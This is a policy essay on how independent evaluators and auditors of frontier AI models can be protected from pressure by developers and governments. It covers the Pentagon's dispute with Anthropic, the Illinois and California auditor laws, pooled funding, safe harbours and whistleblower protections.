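The US government has used a visa ban to penalise a watchdog, though over social media and not AI. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, the campaign group that X had sued. He already lived in the United States as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. A foreign researcher at an American AI evaluator could reasonably worry about similar treatment. But the risk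 to evaluators is probably smaller, because the State Department was objecting to campaigns about speech, and evaluators mostly criticise how models behave.

Government contracts and grants are common, but there is little evidence that they stop recipients from speaking out. METR has a contract with the EU AI Office. AISI's Alignment Project, which also has outside partners, announced 60 grants in February 2026 and has £27 million in total funding. Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to be polite about AISI, and may also keep quiet if ministers weaken it. This concern is inferred from the funding, not from a documented case of anyone holding back.

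The argument that evaluators hold back because they fear the government's power over clearances and tax rules is even more speculative. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, so a private evaluator that wanted to help might need clearances, which officials can refuse. A nonprofit relies on tax rules that make donations cheaper. These powers are real, but a watchdog may not change what it says because of them.

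Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice and Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn questioned the Trump administration's approach under their own names in the same article that quoted the anonymous officials. Neither tests unreleased models for a living, so their openness is weak evidence that evaluators who work with CAISI feel as free to criticise the government. A survey could ask those evaluators whether they feel free to criticise officials as well as developers.

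### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also punish developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the government would phase out its use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic after a dispute involving the Pentagon.

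The government was not consistent in how it treated Anthropic. CAISI renegotiated its testing agreement with the company while the Pentagon was trying to stop using its products. On 1 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" and that it had "done what we asked". Two days later the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026). Michael has since joined the Super Intelligence Force, the group Trump set up to lead his AI policy.

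An evaluator could learn from this that officials punish companies that resist them, and that an evaluator seen as close to such a company might suffer too. The closest example is Collin Burns, who was director of CAISI for four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware.

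When choosing someone to test a company's models, it is fair to ask whether they used to work there, and accountants would ask too. But Burns had already given up the financial tie, and the officials' concern arose during a political fight with Anthropic. Many people in AI evaluation once worked for a leading developer. Those who hope for a government job now know that a connection to a company may count against them if that company is in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

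There is little sign that evaluators avoided Anthropic because of the designation. METR moved six employees into the company in October, about six weeks after Michael repeated the designation, and SecureBio agreed to review part of Anthropic's risk report. As far as outsiders can tell, neither gave up much by doing so, because neither is known to rely on the Pentagon for its work.

The dispute could distort a government evaluator's work more directly, by influencing which findings it publishes. Officials who want to punish a developer may welcome harsh findings about its models but not about a rival's. Even if every report they allowed out were accurate, readers would get a misleading picture of which company was more dangerous. CAISI has stopped publishing, but it could guard against this by resuming and committing to publish results from the same tests for every developer on a fixed schedule.

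## Laws and standards meant to protect independence

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require AI developers to let an outside auditor check their safety practices. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, and researchers and evaluators have proposed many more rules. Most of these rules would remove one kind of dependence but not the others.

### Access under the EU's code of practice

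Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and enough time. Charnock and colleagues interpret one standard for this, "best practice", as black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models. They suggest that the code's two other standards should mean more:

- The state of the art would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with significantly greater abilities.
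- More innovative processes would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for a dramatic advance or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

Linking access to how much a model has changed would stop a developer from giving evaluators minimal access to a major new model. But this link is the researchers' interpretation, and signatories don't have to follow it.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model after its developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the tests. The pollution reforms in Gujarat relied partly on repeat tests, which an AI evaluator can't arrange if the model is no longer available.

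Better access might not make an evaluator feel secure, because the developer chooses its evaluators. The developer could give generous access to every evaluator it appoints and never reappoint one that embarrassed it, so *p* in the access model would stay above zero.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Retaining an auditor ordinarily means choosing and paying it, so the act leaves both powers with the developer.

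Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of audit reports, so a developer could no longer keep an audit entirely private, which many voluntary agreements allow.

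The audits required by Illinois's SB 315 check whether a company follows its own safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. The framework must cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer can't ignore those subjects, but it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less about them.

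A legal duty to hire an auditor could even make auditors more cautious, because every large developer would need an audit each year and so become a more valuable client to keep. In the access model's first example (*V* = 1, *d* = 0.8, *p* = 0.3), an auditor publishes a finding only if it is worth more than 1.2. If the new law doubles *V* and the developer can still change auditors, the threshold rises to 2.4. If someone other than the developer assigned the auditor and *p* fell to 0.05, the threshold would be 0.4, even with the higher *V*. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the reason for combining a duty to be audited with a rule about who chooses the auditor.

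### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving the auditors.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire a verification organisation. A developer that wants an assessment can choose the organisation and pay it "at reasonable market rates", but can't make the payment depend on the result.

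That rule prevents only the most obvious kind of pressure. An auditor with a fixed fee can still worry about losing next year's contract. Credit ratings rose slightly when S&P began charging the borrowers it rated, and inspectors reported fewer violations when factories paid them.

Under SB 813, auditors that are too lenient risk having their approval suspended. The agency must write procedures for suspension, and must consider conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's integrity. But the agency would have to notice the leniency first, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat an auditor's tests.

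The law's rules on redaction are of limited use because they apply to a verification organisation's annual report on its own methods, funding and governance. The organisation must describe what kind of information it has removed from the published report and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law gives it no right to publish what it finds out about a developer.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must refuse an audit if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The law also forbids auditors from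 retaliating against their employees for whistleblowing.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Neither waiting period appears in the summary of the final version.

AB 1405 may not cover much of what METR does. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a voluntary study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models would probably not count as a covered audit.

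### What California's experts recommended in November

Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster, but he gave no new dates in his November announcement. In September he asked a group of experts to consider whether the state should require evaluators to be embedded in leading AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November after consulting the four experts and the state's emergency services office.

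The Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Neither the announcement nor the main press summaries of the recommendations mention a duty to embed evaluators. Testing at every stage would require evaluators to be involved almost continuously, but a company might argue that evaluators could do this from their own offices.

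The recommendations go well beyond existing laws on selecting auditors. California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This is a first-hand statement from a named speaker, unlike Bauer-Kahan's account of what evaluators had told her.

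Evaluators would also get "sufficient access" to models and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* instead describes full access to the people and information evaluators need. The difference could matter a great deal when legislators write the law, because OpenAI would presumably call its November agreements sufficient.

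Wiblin also reports that companies would have to prove they were complying with the state's standards. If they couldn't, a court could make proof a condition of developing further models. When a company withholds evidence under the current agreements, the evaluator's conclusions become less convincing. Under this rule, withholding evidence would weaken the company's own case, so the evaluator would have less need to bargain.

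None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could put it into effect immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

State control would also make evaluators dependent on the state. California officials could revoke the licence of an evaluator that criticised them, or stop assigning it work. Random assignment would reduce that risk, because no official would choose who got the next evaluation.

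### Pooled funding

A developer can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would collect money from leading AI companies and then select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies.

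They compare it to Germany's system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a boiler inspection association, which became the first of the organisations known as TÜV. But a boiler's owner has a strong reason to want it inspected properly, since it could kill the people who work there. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model might fall on people with no connection to the developer.

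In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh, a researcher at the federation, wants governments as well as companies to contribute. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

A fund would make evaluators much less financially dependent on any single developer, but the fund itself might still depend on the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial money. If companies could reduce their contributions after unfavorable reports, the fund's managers would have a reason to choose lenient assessors. Fixing the contributions by law would avoid this.

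Pooled money also can't guarantee evaluators access to a developer's systems. METR already refuses payment from AI companies but still depends on them for access. A fund would help commercial evaluators more than it would help METR, unless companies had to accept whichever assessor the fund sent.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period. This would reduce the pressure because an evaluator that will soon leave anyway has less future access to lose. With *d* = 0.8 and three rounds left, future access is worth about 1.95 instead of 4, and the publication threshold at *p* = 0.3 falls from 1.2 to about 0.59. Rotation could also weaken friendships, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works and might rely on its staff for explanations.

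The table compares these rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, as the client | Audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer may pay, but not by result | From 1 January 2027, with approval criteria due a year later |
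| California AB 1405 | Does not appear to change this | Does not appear to change this | Registry and ban on unregistered auditors by 1 January 2029 |
| California's November recommendations | Possibly the state | Developers would pay fees | Not yet law |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Companies, through the fund | Not yet adopted |

### Standards for publication and conflicts of interest

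The voluntary standard AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

A shared standard can still help an evaluator negotiate. Asking for the usual terms is easier than asking for special treatment, and the public can see when a developer offers less. But the standard is voluntary. When SecureBio got less time than agreed to assess Astra, it could do little more than disclose this.

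*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a much fuller set of rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would choose their own methods and criteria instead of just confirming the developer's tests. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one.

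A regulator with the full report could have checked the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study. Sending the report to the board might help when executives have kept a problem from their directors, but directors share the company's interest in avoiding bad publicity.

The proposal also defines four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The first level is the best current practice, and auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, according to the proposal. Such labels would help prevent confusion like that over GPT-4, when some people mistook METR's early research for an audit.

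Many of the proposal's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if governments adopted it. They also know better than most how current agreements fail. Their employers' stake is a reason to look carefully at who would enforce the rules. The proposal recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit American public companies.

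### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Campaigners and independent testers can work without a company's invitation, but the company can still close their accounts or sue them. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect good-faith safety research by promising not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for testing that the terms of use normally forbid (a technical safe harbour).

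Two years later, in January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still listed safe harbours among the steps that policymakers and developers should take. It recommends limiting them to researchers who follow established good practice, and making sure that victims can hold someone responsible if research causes harm. SB 813 concerns independent assessment but contains no protection for researchers whom a company hasn't invited.

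A company's promise of safe harbour is still a form of permission, which the company could withdraw or deny to a critic it decided had not acted in good faith. A law would be more secure because a court would decide whether the critic had acted in good faith. Even a good safe harbour would not have protected the Midas Project from OpenAI's subpoena, and it would not let anyone test an unreleased model.

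### Protection for insiders

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report "certain risks or noncompliance", as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) summarised it. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to show that the company broke a rule, so the law covers some lawful but dangerous conduct, which whistleblower laws often miss. Employees can also sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

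SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who told METR that managers had ignored a warning could be less protected than one who told the managers' boss.

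The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, has a similar gap. It would protect disclosures to regulators, members of Congress and supervisors, but not specifically to evaluators. It too could protect a warning about lawful conduct, because it would cover failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger as well as violations of federal law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks protection for AI staff might attract enough votes in the next Congress to override a presidential veto, though he presents this as less certain than some of his other predictions.

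In November 2025 the EU AI Office opened a channel for people to send it anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. A report must concern a suspected breach, not just a danger, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless decision may also be a breach. The channel gives no special protection to someone who tells an outside evaluator instead.

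This gap matters because evaluators depend heavily on what staff tell them. California's November recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators could also protect employees who report concerns to licensed evaluators. Since California would keep a list of those evaluators, a company couldn't easily claim that an employee had leaked secrets to a random outsider.

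### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro.

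The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could still embarrass companies that have no auditor, but a company can satisfy it by choosing a friendly one. Public promises have also failed before. Less than three months after Altman promised "employee-like access", OpenAI signed agreements that fell well short of it.

### Objections to audit markets

Scholl doubts that licensing would stop auditors from competing to be lenient. The US government had certified the credit rating agencies, yet banks still shopped among them for favorable ratings before the 2008 crisis. Penalties for bad audits can also be tiny. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a $745,000 fine.

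Scholl does not expect customers to solve the problem either. Someone buying a building wants strict fire safety rules because they don't want it to burn down. But other people would bear much of the risk from an AI product, so its buyer might see minimal compliance as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

The plan Scholl was criticising would have partly shielded certified developers from lawsuits, but SB 813 would not. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit about harm but doesn't decide the case, so developers gain less from a lenient certificate. Having the state assign auditors would address competition among auditors more directly. Scholl fears that random assignment would remove auditors' reason to improve their methods. The state could preserve that reason by giving more work to auditors whose results hold up when another team repeats their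 tests. This would work better for test scores than for judgements about how worrying the scores are.

Companies also object that giving evaluators more access can be dangerous. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters may learn how to defeat them, and one who works for several developers could accidentally share one developer's information with another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, secure reading rooms and software that lets evaluators study a model without copying it.

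This objection justifies withholding technical details from the public, but not letting the developer decide what to withhold. A columnist in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could make that decision. The public report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. California's proposal to give the state unredacted findings would also help, but the public might still learn very little. SB 53 already exempts companies' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. If legislators treated audit findings the same way, the public would depend on officials to disclose any problems.

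A shortage of experts without ties to developers is harder to fix. Wiblin, who supports California's plan, says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth. Waiting periods would leave even fewer. Koivula and Tlaie also note that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time.

The same few people also help to write the rules. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the lead author of AEF-1 and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. He also contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53. Transluce is one of OpenAI's four assessors. This overlap shows how small the field is. It isn't improper, and California should draw on people with his experience.

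*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations share specialists through subcontracts and joint teams. Someone with a recent tie to a developer could then help design the tests while others interpreted the results. Banning everyone with a past connection might make auditors less independent, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model may depend on the developer's staff for explanations, as the New York Fed's examiners depended on bankers.

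Mandatory audits can also become routine paperwork, as O'Shaughnessy has warned. His employer, the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, a company could point to its clean audit even if the auditor had never examined what went wrong.

Illinois seems especially vulnerable to this, because its auditors will check companies against promises the companies wrote themselves. California's recommendation that the state set minimum standards would help. The rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion expires when the facts behind it change would also help, since a model can change within weeks of an annual audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology wants auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. Evaluators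 have so far mostly avoided discussing those incentives in their published reports.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that mandatory audits can become useful, but Illinois has so far adopted only an audit requirement, not the reforms that made Gujarat's audits more accurate.
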